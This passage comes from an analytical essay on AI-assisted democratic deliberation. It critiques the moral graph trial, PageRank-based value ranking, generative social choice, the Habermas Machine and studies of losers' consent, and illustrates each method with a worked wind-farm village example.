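An earlier account of the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), describes a stricter rule for drawing arrows. People could give four possible answers, including that the person became less wise and that the two values are unrelated. The software discarded an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too varied. Of the 71 possible arrows with enough votes, it discarded only two for disagreement about direction. The 2024 paper reports 100 arrows and a simple-majority rule, and doesn't explain the difference.

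Either way, few people judged each arrow. If all 500 participants judged three stories each, they made 1,500 judgments, an average of at most 15 for each of the 100 arrows. Some stories must have been about pairs that never got an arrow, so the actual average was lower. When 9 of 15 people say yes, the 60% majority has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so a different 15 people might well have voted the other way.

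### The case against averaging and bridging

Klingefjord and colleagues give two reasons for not averaging values, counting votes for them or looking for ones with support across groups. First, values depend on context, and an average loses the information about which value suits which context. Second, people learn, so averaging would mean "choosing the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge".

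The first reason counts against pooling all contexts in one vote, but organisers could hold a separate vote on the cards for each context.

The second argument is stronger. Suppose 70 of 100 parents hold the discipline card and 30 hold the curiosity card, but 25 of the 70 would agree that curiosity is wiser if they heard the case for it. Discipline wins 70 to 30 if we count cards, but 55 parents favour curiosity if we ask whether moving from discipline to curiosity is wiser. But a deliberative poll might show the same thing, because it also lets people hear arguments before they vote. The argument also assumes that people usually improve when they change, yet someone who has become cynical may sincerely report that she no longer needs the ideals she had at 20.

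The moral graph also relies on aggregation. A majority decides each arrow, so the arrows can form a cycle, as the three library readers' majority preferences did. The institute says the graph has the benefits of bridging without the mathematics, because Republicans and Democrats often agreed that a third value was wiser than either of their own. It checked its data for such agreement, but a simple majority doesn't guarantee it. With equal numbers of Republican and Democratic judges, an arrow has a 52.5% majority if 95% of one party and 10% of the other support it, but it would score only 0.095 under the bridging formula.

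### How PageRank chooses the winner

To find the winning card in each context, the researchers used PageRank, the method that Google's founders developed for ranking web pages by the links between them. Imagine a reader who starts at a random card. At each step, she follows one of the arrows leaving her card with probability *α*, called the damping factor, and otherwise jumps to a card picked at random. If no arrow leaves her card, she always jumps. A card's score is the share of her time that she spends there in the long run. With *n* cards, the score of card *i* is

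*sᵢ* = (1 − *α*)/*n* + *α*(Σ *sⱼ*/*kⱼ* + *z*/*n*),

where the sum covers every card *j* with an arrow to *i*, *kⱼ* is the number of arrows leaving *j*, and *z* is the total score of the cards that no arrow leaves.

Suppose Ruth's village has five cards about the wind farm. A is "An unspoilt ridge", B is "Clean power for everyone", C is "A fair vote", D is Ruth's "A say while it still counts", and E is "Good relations between neighbours". Judges think that moving from A, B or C to D makes a person wiser, and so does moving from D to E. With the usual damping factor of 0.85 and arrows that all count equally, the scores are:

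| Card | Incoming arrows | Score | Score without the arrow from D to E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0 | 0.095 each | 0.132 each |
| D | 3 | 0.336 | 0.470 |
| E | 1 | 0.380 | 0.132 |

E wins although it has only one incoming arrow. This makes sense if that arrow is right, because E is then wiser than a card that is wiser than all the others. But suppose 8 of 15 judges supported the arrow. If one of them had answered differently, the arrow would have disappeared, and E would have fallen from first place to a tie for last. The council would then try to give residents a say in the plan instead of trying to keep the peace between them.

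Even with six cards pointing to D, E would still win, and D needs seven to come first. D also wins the original example if the damping factor is below two-thirds. Neither the paper nor the institute's report gives the damping factor or explains whether arrows with more votes count for more. The institute refers readers to its code for details of the aggregation, so anyone reusing the method would need to look up both settings there.

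Weighting the arrows by votes wouldn't necessarily help. The usual weighted version of PageRank divides what a card passes on among its outgoing arrows, in proportion to their weights. D has only one outgoing arrow, so E receives everything D passes on, whether 8 or all 15 judges supported the arrow. Organisers could instead let D keep a share equal to the share of judges who didn't support the arrow. If 60% supported it and the arrows into D were unanimous, D would beat E by 0.444 to 0.309. For E to come first, about 88% of judges would need to support the arrow from D to E.

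### Why pass votes along at all?

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* (2023), the design that preceded the trial, explains why PageRank is used. Suppose Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same about Carla's. If Alice considers Betty wise on this subject, it seems reasonable to count Alice as supporting Carla's value too, because Betty should be a good judge of it. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this with recruitment, where asking everyone in the world for the best person they know and following the referrals would work better than asking everyone to vote for a candidate.

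Alice endorsed Betty's card, but that doesn't mean she trusts Betty's judgment about other cards. Under the original design, participants would decide whether another value was more comprehensive than their own, so the arrow leaving Betty's card would reflect the views of people like Betty. Participants in the trial instead judged stories about values near their own that other people had often supplied. The arrow leaving Betty's card might therefore come entirely from people who never held her value.

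The researchers acknowledge that they assume transitivity: if D is wiser than A and E is wiser than D, then E is wiser than A. They say this seems to hold for at least one step, because participants accepted neighbouring cards as wiser than their own. But that supports only single arrows, and transitivity is a claim about two arrows in a row. In the village, the organisers could test it by asking people about a move straight from "An unspoilt ridge" to "Good relations between neighbours". Many would probably say that someone who made that move had given up on the ridge.

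The design also included a setting for how far to follow the arrows to find a winner. A low setting keeps the result close to the values people voted for, while a high one allows results that few of them would have chosen. The institute presents this as a possible trade-off between democratic legitimacy and wisdom. Organisers who use the method should publish the ranking at both extremes so that people can see what following the arrows changed.

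### The 500-person trial

The trial took place in 2023 with a grant from OpenAI and used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The 500 participants matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three scenarios: the Christian girl considering an abortion, the boy who won't do his homework, or a user asking what weapons the January 6th rioters carried. Half of them finished within 15 minutes, and 97% reached a values card. In the end, 100 arrows connected the 85 merged cards.

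Afterwards, participants rated the process on scales from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as agreement.

| What participants reported | Share |
|---|---|
| They felt well represented | 89.1% |
| Their value had a fair position in the graph | 89% |
| They gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
| They learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

The second figure is the most relevant to a collective decision, because it includes people whose value didn't win. Participants saw their own card between one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and said whether the position was fair. Elsewhere, the researchers describe the same 89% as the share of people whose card was voted less wise who endorsed the winning card over their own. That is a much stronger claim, since someone can accept that they lost fairly without thinking the winner was better.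 Telling participants how others had voted may also have encouraged them to agree.

The researchers also checked whether people who began with slogans felt less well represented, and found no correlation. They take this as a sign that the process is robust against ideology. The result suggests that these participants didn't feel tricked, but it can't show whether a political campaign could influence the graph. To test that, researchers could show some participants a campaign before their interviews and compare the resulting cards and arrows.

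For comparison, the researchers ran two exercises on Polis, the voting website used for Collective Constitutional AI, with 300 Americans in each. One repeated that project's general request for chatbot rules, and the other asked about the abortion scenario. Participants in the moral graph trial gave higher ratings than the Polis participants on every relevant question, including whether they trusted the process.

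This doesn't show that the graph was responsible. A personal interview that ends with a polished summary of what someone cares about may feel better than voting on strangers' comments, regardless of how the summary is used afterwards. The abortion exercise also started with 25 opening answers from the chatbot interviews, so its participants first voted on the kind of raw statement that the interviews were designed to improve. A better comparison would use the same interview for everyone, then rank the cards by PageRank for half the participants and by votes for the other half.

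The institute designed the method, ran the trial and evaluated the results. It acknowledged the main limitation of the ratings, which is that participants had never used a model trained on the graph. It expected satisfaction to fall once a graph had consequences that some people disliked.

### Only one cycle

The arrows formed one small cycle, which the software ignored when ranking the cards. The researchers present the graph's coherence as a sign that Americans largely agree about which values are wiser, even on contentious subjects.

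With so few arrows, cycles had little chance to form. Eighty-five cards make 3,570 possible pairs, and 100 arrows cover fewer than 3% of them. If the arrows joined random pairs and pointed in random directions, they would form about 0.5 three-card cycles on average. The real arrows were concentrated among similar cards, where cycles are more likely, so one cycle is fewer than expected by chance. But it is much weaker evidence of agreement than if participants had compared most of the pairs.

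GPT-4 could also have produced much of the consistency, because it selected the card each story started from and the card it ended with. If its stories regularly led towards the same sort of card, and participants tended to say yes, the arrows would rarely form a cycle.

### Did expertise rise to the top?

Klingefjord and colleagues hope their method will surface expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance. They tested this on the abortion scenario by treating people who had had or considered an abortion as experts. A language model found 60 conversations in which participants mentioned this experience, and those conversations produced 20 values. The most common was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in about 13 of the conversations (22%). As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this value rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in the ranking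 by direct votes.

The result shows that PageRank can favour a different value from the one a vote would favour. It is weak evidence that the method finds expertise, because it concerns only one value in one scenario. Most of the conversations with experts produced other values, and the researchers don't report how those 19 ranked.

The participant behind the "Religious Adherence" card would probably count as an expert under this definition, because she had a pregnancy scare herself. Yet her card lost to "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT would consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of personal conscience. The researchers count this as a success because the winning card is less ideological. It may well be the better guide for a chatbot, but the process ranked an expert's value below one that others preferred.

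The researchers could test the claim on a subject with an independent measure of expertise. They might ask nurses and members of the public how to break bad news, hide who wrote each card, and check whether the nurses' cards rank higher. Even then, they would need patients to judge whether the top-ranked cards led to better conversations.

### Transfer to other scenarios

Participants judged cards from other scenarios wise about as often as cards from their own, but the software had picked cards likely to appeal to them. It drew the cards from a pool of 24, which included the 12 cards with the highest approval so far.

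The test was also about individual cards, while a moral graph depends on the order between them. Curiosity might be wiser than discipline for a boy avoiding his homework but less wise for a teenager learning to drive. The trial didn't test whether arrows from one scenario hold in another. A simple test would put the same pair of cards into stories about two different situations and compare the votes.

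### Stories that persuade

A language model writes the argument for every arrow, and participants read no argument against it. The researchers call susceptibility to the model's bias an obvious drawback, and say more work is needed to find out how much a convincing story can sway people. They also defend the stories as a form of deliberation, in which people learn from one another's moral reasoning before they judge. But in this trial the reasoning came from GPT-4, and no one argued for staying with discipline, whereas a deliberative poll gives people both sides.

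Other experiments suggest that this matters. In the study by Teng and colleagues, people rated immoral acts differently after talking for five minutes with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), ChatGPT's advice influenced participants' answers about whether to sacrifice one person to save five, even when the advice came without an argument. The effect may be smaller in the moral graph trial because participants weren't getting advice about what to do. Still, if people follow a recommendation given without reasons, their agreement with a story is poor evidence that they weighed its reasoning.

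Klingefjord and colleagues suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' interviews. This would help, though someone would still have to choose which stories to show. Reversing the story is a more direct check. Half the judges could read about the parent who moves from discipline to curiosity, and the other half about a parent whose son is curious about everything but finishes nothing, and who decides he needs discipline. If 80% of the first group and 70% of the second say the parent became wiser, the judges are responding to the storytelling. Organisers should draw an arrow only if most judges accept the story in one direction and most reject it in the other.

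### Conflicts that look like agreement

The method leaves out conflicts that it can't resolve. Klingefjord and colleagues say that they had to do this in only about 4% of cases, and that many conflicts about values are illusions. People may be repeating slogans or thinking of different contexts, and a third value can often balance two conflicting ones. For questions about who wins and who loses, the institute's design uses cycles as a warning. Each group would claim that its own value was wiser, so the arrows would form a cycle, and the organisers would remove them and settle the question some other way.

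This warning can fail when one group is larger. Suppose 60 of 100 villagers want the turbines and 40 don't, and each side insists that its own value is wiser. Under a simple majority, the 60 produce an arrow from "An unspoilt ridge" to "Clean power for everyone". There is no cycle, so the village appears to consider clean power wiser, when the arrow only reflects which side has more people. The stricter rule from 2023 would probably discard this arrow, because a substantial minority disagrees about its direction. That makes the stricter rule the better choice for a council, even though it leaves more questions open.

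The trial was about how a chatbot should talk to strangers, and few participants had anything to gain from the answer. In the village, people's homes and incomes depend on the result. A farmer who would receive rent for the turbines has a reason to judge "Clean power for everyone" wiser, no matter how moving the story is. The council could still use wiser-than judgments to find considerations that both sides respect, such as planning with the people who live nearby, and use another method to choose between the ridge and the quarry.

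### Does "wiser" favour mild values?

A card can win by balancing another value with more considerations, so the definition favours cards that include a bit of everything. Someone who believes abortion is murder doesn't think that belief needs balancing, and neither does someone who believes the decision belongs to the woman alone. The arrows reported from the trial tend to lead towards the qualities of a patient counsellor. Participants preferred curiosity over discipline, engaging with a person's confusion over helping them follow their intuition, and helping users think critically about different viewpoints over listing those viewpoints.

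The institute replies that it looks for more comprehensive values, which aren't necessarily more general. The cards in a story are also about equally detailed, so a vague card shouldn't have an advantage over a specific one. That answers part of the objection, since "Igniting Curiosity" is as specific as "Inspiring Discipline". But a specific card can be mild, and the trial can't distinguish a preference for wisdom from a preference for gentle advice. Mildness may suit a chatbot that talks to millions of people, but a council deciding whether to build on a ridge might learn very little from a winning card like "Good relations between neighbours".

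Organisers could look for this bias by asking a separate group who haven't seen the graph to rate how forceful each card is. If the forceful cards almost always lose, organisers should ask the people who hold them what the winning card leaves out.

A participant in an online discussion, *Full-Stack Alignment Paper / Idea from Edelman, Lowe et al*, raises the more basic problem that people may hold the wrong values and be unable to recognise it. The arrows are supposed to help by letting a wiser minority win over the majority, but the majority still has to recognise the better value. In a town where most people looked down on migrants, judges might well decide that someone who had stopped worrying about migrants' welfare had become wiser. Voting and averaging have the same weakness, but their results aren't described as wiser.

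### What followed the trial

After the trial, the institute planned a graph with 100 scenarios and participants from around the world, and estimated that recruitment and computing would cost $50,000. In the 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were training a model on a new, larger graph and would soon know whether users preferred that model.

No test of such a model seems to have been published. In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord promised an openly available model, a dataset, an academic paper and an evaluation by crowd workers within about six months. The final report on the grant contains no results. It says the project had obtained its funding from other sources and refers readers to the institute's newsletter.

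The Meaning Alignment Institute did release a model in 2024, described in its *WiseLLama-8B*. The model is a version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model, and it marks the parts of its answers that a particular value inspired. The developers trained it on artificial conversations. For each one, a language model identified what was important to attend to in the user's situation. The description mentions neither a moral graph nor a test with users, and states that no paper accompanies the model. The model therefore uses the idea of attentional policies, but apparently not the public's judgments about which are wiser.

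The larger graph also seems to have changed. The Meaning Alignment Institute's undated project list, *Research Applications*, describes it as synthetic, which suggests that language models would supply the values. A synthetic graph may be useful for training, but it would lack the legitimacy that comes from asking people. The same page proposes using moral graphs in San Francisco's housing policy debates and mentions talks with groups interested in peacebuilding. The housing proposal had no funding, and there appear to be no published results from any use outside AI.

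Nobody independent of the institute appears to have replicated the trial either. The institute has released its code and data from the original graph, so other researchers could recalculate the rankings with different damping factors and stricter rules for arrows. Testing whether reversed stories would produce the same arrows would require new participants.

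## Drafting shared statements from many interviews

A moral graph can only rank existing cards. Other methods use a language model to write new text from what people said. The aim is to produce text that more of them will accept than anything they wrote themselves. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the Brexit referendum as an example of what a fixed list of options can leave out. Voters had to choose between staying in the European Union and a clean break with it, although a compromise might have had more support.

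### One statement for every 20 residents

Fish and colleagues produce a set of statements, which may contradict one another, to show what views a population holds and how common each one is. They use a language model for two tasks:

- The *discriminative query* predicts how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement.
- The *generative query* writes a statement for a given number of people within a group. If that number is 20, the aim is to make the twentieth-highest rating in the group as high as possible.

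Suppose 100 residents of Ruth's village have given interviews and the council wants five statements, one for every 20 residents. The software repeats three steps:

1. Write a statement that 20 of the remaining residents should rate highly.
2. Predict how each remaining resident would rate it, and assign the 20 with the highest ratings to it.
3. Remove those 20 residents and start again with the rest.

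In this invented example, 45 residents want turbines on the ridge soon, 35 want a smaller wind farm at the quarry, 12 want no turbines anywhere, and 8 mainly want a share of the income. Ratings run from 0 to 6.

| Round | Statement | Residents assigned to it | Lowest rating among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build on the ridge soon | 20 ridge supporters | 6 |
| 2 | Build at the quarry and plan it with residents | 20 quarry supporters | 6 |
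| 3 | Build on the ridge soon, in other words | 20 ridge supporters | 6 |
| 4 | Keep turbines off the ridge | 12 opponents and 8 quarry supporters | 5 |
| 5 | The village should benefit from whatever gets built | 5 ridge supporters, 7 quarry supporters and the 8 who want a share of the income | 3 |

Only 20 residents remain in the last round, so the statement has to suit all of them and comes out bland. The eight who want a share of the income are too few to get a statement of their own.

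Fish and colleagues prove that, if the model performs both tasks perfectly, any 20 residents with shared views get some representation. If all 20 would give the same statement a certain rating, such as 6, at least one of them is assigned a statement they rate at least that highly. This is because all 20 are still in the pool until the software assigns the first of them, so it could have written the statement they share. Whatever it wrote instead must have had at least 20 ratings of 6, and the first of the 20 residents to leave the pool must have given it one.

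The guarantee covers only that first person. The other 19 could all get statements they dislike, and the set would still pass. Fish and colleagues also require each statement to represent an equal number of people. Without that condition, most of the statements could go to a small group as long as every large group had one.

### The abortion pilot

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write about abortion policy and rate five example statements. Software using GPT-4o then wrote five new statements. A second sample of 100 people rated these, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of these 100 people, 54 said their assigned statement captured their view "exceptionally" and 30 said "excellently". Only one gave a rating below "well", the midpoint of the scale.

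A much simpler method did almost as well. When the researchers gave GPT-4o everyone's written answers and asked for five statements in a single prompt, 50 people gave their assigned statement the rating "exceptionally", 28 chose "excellently" and 3 chose a rating below "well". That puts 78 of 100 people in the top two ratings, compared with 84 for the algorithm, and the difference could be chance. The pilot is therefore better evidence that five statements can cover most American opinion on abortion than that the algorithm is needed to write them.

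Three of the algorithm's five statements were nearly identical defences of legal abortion. This was roughly proportional, since about 60 people in the first sample held that view. But about eight people had preferred an example statement that allowed abortion in the first trimester and restricted it afterwards, and none of the five clearly represented them, although a compromise might well start from their view.

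The model's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 87% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the model had a lot of information about each person, who had written about abortion at length and rated four other statements about it.

GPT-4o was worse at identifying which people could agree with one another, so the researchers used clustering software to find like-minded groups and had the model write a statement for each. They kept the statement with the best predicted ratings. For a population too large to fit into one prompt, they propose drawing a random sample in each round. They prove that the sample does not need to grow with the population, provided people's opinions have some structure.

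### Sharing out words instead of statements

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) offers a way to include smaller groups. The organisers limit the total number of words instead of the number of statements, and each group controls a share of the words equal to its share of the people.

If the council allows 200 words for its 100 residents, each resident controls two words. "Residents should get a share of the income from any turbines" has 11 words, so six supporters can get it included. The eight residents who got nothing under the earlier rule now get their statement included, while the 45 ridge supporters control 90 words.

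Boehmer and colleagues also show that, even if the model writes perfectly, prediction errors of up to one point in either direction could leave everyone in a large group with a statement two points worse than one they would all have preferred. They prove that no method using such predictions can guarantee a smaller gap. In the abortion pilot, the average error was close to one point, so some errors must have been larger.

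They tested their software on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments from 41 participants in an online discussion about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. On all four datasets, its statements got higher average ratings than those from four simpler methods. But the ratings came from GPT-4o, because the researchers could not ask the people who had written the comments. They used one prompt when writing the statements and another when scoring them, and the two prompts' ratings correlated only weakly, so at least one prompt must often have produced ratings that differed from what people would have given.

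### The Habermas Machine

A set of contradictory statements shows the council what residents think but doesn't give it a text to adopt. The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described in the journal *Science* in 2024, looks for a single statement that a whole group can endorse. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose work on reaching understanding through discussion inspired it. The process has five steps:

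1. Each member of the group writes an opinion.
2. A language model drafts several candidate statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
5. The members criticise the winning statement, and the models use their comments to produce a revised one.

According to Fish and colleagues, the voting rule is Markus Schulze's, which can pick a winner even when majorities form a cycle. Suppose the second model predicts that, out of seven people, five prefer statement A to B, five prefer B to C, and four prefer C to A. Schulze's rule compares chains of majorities, and a chain's strength is the size of its smallest majority. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 5, which beats C's direct majority of 4 over A, so A wins. Because these votes are only predictions, the model can eliminate the best statement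 before anyone has read it if it misjudges the group.

*Habermolt* (2026) reports that participants in a large British study rated the machine's statements above those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the machine's statements, and that the system incorporated dissenting views instead of simply following the majority. The lead is modest, and comparing written statements can't measure other things a good mediator does, such as noticing who has stopped talking.

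The machine also doesn't inform participants, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out, so somebody would still have to tell the villagers how loud the turbines are. *Habermolt* adds that people must still read drafts, write comments and come back as the discussion develops, so their attention limits how far the process can grow.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises an argument by Volpe (2025) that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because he did not think discussion should be designed to end in consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the choices of target, training data and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for.

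*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests, in answer to Volpe, that common ground can include a clear account of a disagreement. The villagers might agree that the company should consult them before choosing a site, but disagree about whether the ridge is acceptable. They could then vote on the ridge. A statement that describes this disagreement seems a better target for a divided village than one that avoids mentioning the ridge. But somebody has to choose that target, so the suggestion doesn't answer Palomo Hernández.

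### Ending with a vote, or building fairness into the writing

The Habermas Machine uses predicted votes to choose its draft, but the process described in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and Irwin, 2023) puts the finished text to a real vote. In its collective dialogues, participants discuss a question online and vote on one another's answers. Software selects answers that have support across groups (bridging), and GPT-4 turns them into policy clauses. Experts and members of the public revise the clauses before the final vote.

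They ran the process three times with Americans to write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. It can take as little as two weeks and cost about $10,000 with more than 1,500 participants, or less than $7 each. Between 75% and 81% of people supported the guidelines, and support was at least 70% in every group by age, gender, religion, race, education and party. It is hard to know how much of that support was due to the process without comparing these guidelines to a set written in the ordinary way, since sensible advice on vaccines, for example, might have been popular however it was written.

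The University of Waterloo thesis *Deliberative Machines* pairs its reflective interviews with a method for writing fair consensus statements. The software builds a statement one token at a time, using each person's stated opinion to estimate how well a possible continuation suits them. To produce a single statement, it scores each text by how well it suits the person it suits least, and searches for the text with the highest score. Another version chooses among statements at random, with probabilities that maximise the Nash product, which is people's benefits multiplied together. This gives groups a fair chance of a text they like, but a council may find it hard to defend a policy chosen by lottery.

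In the thesis's experiments, the search produced statements that suited the worst-off person better than those from simpler methods. The experiments measured this by the probability a language model assigned to a statement given that person's opinion, so the result still needs checking with real people.

### What changes with interview transcripts

If the council asked Ruth for a short opinion, she might write "No turbines on the ridge." The software would probably group her with the residents who want no turbines anywhere. Her interview also covers the quarry and her wish to help plan the wind farm, so a model could write a statement that both she and some supporters of wind power would accept. Longer input gives the model more reasons, including conditions that people leave out of a short answer.

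Drafting from interviews also lets the model decide much more of what to leave out, a choice people make themselves when they write a three-sentence opinion. In the German voice interviews described earlier, people spoke an average of 609 words. A hundred such interviews come to about 61,000 words, while five statements of 60 words each come to 300, or about one word in 200. Fish and colleagues also had GPT-4o condense each person's answers into bullet points before drafting the statements, so a reason could be lost at either stage.

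In *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), an AI interviewer held voice interviews with 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about hiring local or foreign workers. Students then drafted policies on these subjects, and a language model predicted from each transcript how strongly the interviewee would support the draft. The model also picked 60 to 90 seconds of the recording that supported its prediction. This selection can hide a mistake, because even when the prediction is wrong, the student hears the interviewee's own voice apparently confirming it.

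The model's predictions matched 82% of the positions that interviewees had given beforehand on two policies, one of which was a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Most interviewees may have opposed so high a wage, so this accuracy should be compared with that of always guessing the majority position. The 82% figure also doesn't show how accurate the model was on the new policies that students wrote.

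Ravi and colleagues built the tool to teach people how to look for agreement, not to make decisions, and it may be suited to teaching. In an experiment with 44 students, those who could hear the recordings reported understanding other perspectives better than those who saw only the predicted levels of support. They also wrote policy statements that acknowledged more points of view.

### Should a model write the public's statement?

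Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue against using language models in formal democratic decisions. One reason is that models tend to leave out points that only a few people made, which might include the best idea in a consultation or a small group's warning that a policy would seriously harm them. They cite an attempt to summarise public comments for an American government agency, in which models subtly but significantly changed the meaning.

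They want a higher standard for models than for human summarisers, though they accept that people are biased too and that a model needn't be perfect to do better. A council can hold its staff to account for a bad summary, and different people's biases may cancel out, whereas one model can repeat the same bias in every consultation.

They also doubt that politics lacks proposals. They may be right about national debates, but a village may have seen only one company's map, and a new option like the quarry could make a difference there. Their suspicion that people approve of generated statements because the statements are vague is harder to dismiss. The abortion statements took clear sides, and the people assigned to the anti-abortion statement strongly disliked the three that defended legal abortion. But a single consensus statement has to please both sides, so it is more likely to be vague.

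Their strongest objection is that people who lose can't check how the model reached its result. If Ruth loses a vote, she can see the count, but she can't inspect how a model chose the words of a statement she dislikes, and running it again might produce different ones. Someone could also hide instructions to the model in their interview answers, which is known as prompt injection.

Fish and colleagues propose to "trust, but verify" by having participants vote on the model's statements alongside statements that other participants had written. The organisers would adopt the model's set only if none of the participants' own statements revealed a large group that the model had left out. Ruth could then check the count herself. Boehmer and colleagues add that their method should only inform political decisions, not make them.

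Lazar and Manuali reply that people would be more critical if the stakes were higher, which seems likely. But they overstate the problem when they say that 16% of people in the abortion pilot saw a significant divergence between the statements and the input behind them. The 16 people were in the second sample, which had supplied no input, and 15 of them still thought their assigned statement captured their view "well" or "very well".

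Their remaining objection is that predicting people's reactions treats their views as fixed. Ruth loses the chance to talk to a neighbour who disagrees with her, which might change her mind or his. In the Habermas Machine's round of criticism, people respond to a text, not to each other. Lazar and Manuali are more open to online forums where people explore one another's views without settling anything. A council could keep generated statements close to that exploratory role by treating them as drafts, which residents discuss and amend before voting on the final text.

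### Checking the drafts

Even a draft can mislead the council if nobody checks it. Predicted support is the easiest part to test, because organisers can show people the real statements and see how they rate them. The model's accuracy on ordinary examples isn't a reliable guide, because software that picks the statements with the highest predicted ratings will tend to pick ones it has overrated. Its predictions are therefore likely to be worst for the statements it selects.

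In the village, the organisers could ask a random 30 of the 100 residents to rate the statement assigned to them. Suppose the model predicted an average rating of 5.2, but the residents' average is 4.1. If the individual errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is about 0.27, so the gap of 1.1 is far too large to be chance. The organisers should then collect ratings from everyone and use them instead of the predictions to reassign residents.

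Real ratings won't reveal a statement that everyone reads in their own way, since people may rate it highly for that reason. A quick test is to write down its opposite. Nobody would support "The village should not benefit from whatever gets built", so the original doesn't settle any disagreement among residents. If the opposite has supporters, the organisers can try the statement on a specific case, as they would before applying the bridging formula.

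Lost reasons are harder to find by sampling. If three residents out of 100 mention the moving shadows that the blades would cast on their houses, someone who reads 20 random transcripts has about a 51% chance of missing all three. The organisers should instead ask every resident, "What is the most important thing you told us that none of these statements mentions?" They can publish the answers beside the statements, with the number of people who gave each answer. The statements may also leave out reasons given by residents who don't reply, so someone should read those residents' transcripts in full.

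## Reaching a decision that people who disagree can accept

Residents can rank their values and approve a shared statement without deciding where the turbines will go. Someone still has to apply the combined record to the options, and that person may influence the result more than any resident interviewed.

### From the record to a choice

One method is to score the options as with Ruth's weighted list, except that an official rates how well each option serves the village's leading values. The weights could come from interviews with residents.

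| | A say while it still counts (40%) | Clean power for everyone (35%) | An unspoilt ridge (25%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight turbines on the ridge | 2 | 10 | 0 | 4.30 |
| Three turbines at the quarry | 7 | 4 | 9 | 6.45 |
| No wind farm | 4 | 0 | 10 | 4.10 |

The quarry wins easily. But suppose the company offers to consult residents about the turbine layout on the ridge. If the official decides that this gives them a say and raises the ridge's rating from 2 to 8, its average rises to 6.70 and it wins. The official therefore has most of the discretion, even though the method looks mechanical. The council could ask the residents who hold each card to rate the options on it, since they know best what they meant. Some might exaggerate to help the option they want, so the council should publish their ratings beside the official's.

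Scoring is harder with a moral graph, which ranks the cards but doesn't show how much people would give up for each one. With only a ranking, the council can be sure of an option only if it does at least as well as the others on every value. In this example, no option does, because each is best on a different value.

The council could instead put the options to a vote after residents have read the combined record. Residents would make the final choice, and Ruth could check the count. The organisers would still decide which options go on the ballot and how much of the record residents see before voting. If they leave out the quarry, nobody can vote for the compromise that Ruth's interview revealed. Voters can also ignore the record, so a majority that wants the turbines on the ridge can outvote everyone who would have to look at them.

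The council could also keep the decision and promise to respond to the record. In Snohomish County, Washington, 29 randomly selected residents wrote 35 recommendations on how the county should use AI. Councillors said they would consider adopting them into law, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). A promise to consider something leaves councillors almost complete discretion. A stricter rule would require them to answer in writing, by a set date, and to address each leading value by name. For example:

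> We have approved eight turbines on the ridge. Residents ranked "A say while it still counts" first, and our decision goes against it because the company chose the site alone. We gave more weight to clean power because three turbines at the quarry would produce less than half as much electricity. Anyone who thinks we have misread the record can write to the clerk by 3 June, and we will reply at the public meeting on 17 June.

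Ruth would still dislike the decision, but she could dispute the electricity figure or ask why it outweighed the value that residents ranked first.

A vote makes sense when the options are clear and the voters will live with the result. A written answer is better when the law leaves the council responsible for the decision. Scoring beforehand helps with either, because it shows which judgements could change the outcome.

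### Accepting a decision after losing

Whichever method the council uses, some residents will not get the outcome they prefer. *Losers' consent* means that they still accept the decision as fair. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving an interview, or hearing from other people who had given one, makes losers more willing to accept a decision.

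The participants were 181 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. An AI interviewer held 45-minute voice interviews with 90 of them about their lives, their work and three policies: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and hiring domestically before considering foreign applicants. In a later session, all 181 voted on the three proposals.

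Before seeing the results, about half of the interviewed people and half of the others explored a visualisation. It placed each interviewee by their predicted support for the proposal and by how relevant their experiences were. They had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high support, where they could read about the interviewees' experiences and hear them in the interviewees' own voices. They listened to about six minutes of audio on average.

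The researchers then arranged for every participant to see decisions that went against their own votes, and chose which profiles to display so that the visualisation matched the result. Supporters of the $30 wage saw people whose predicted support averaged 41%, while opponents saw people whose predicted support averaged 63%.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations. The last column sums the visualisation's effect and its interaction with the interview, which gives the visualisation's effect on people who had already been interviewed.

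| What participants reported | Interview alone | Visualisation alone | Adding the visualisation after an interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Trusting the process | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Understanding how the decisions were made | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Willingness to abide by the decisions | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Respect for other participants | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
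| Learning about the topics | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| Willingness to interact with the others | 0.05 | −0.14 | 0.00 |

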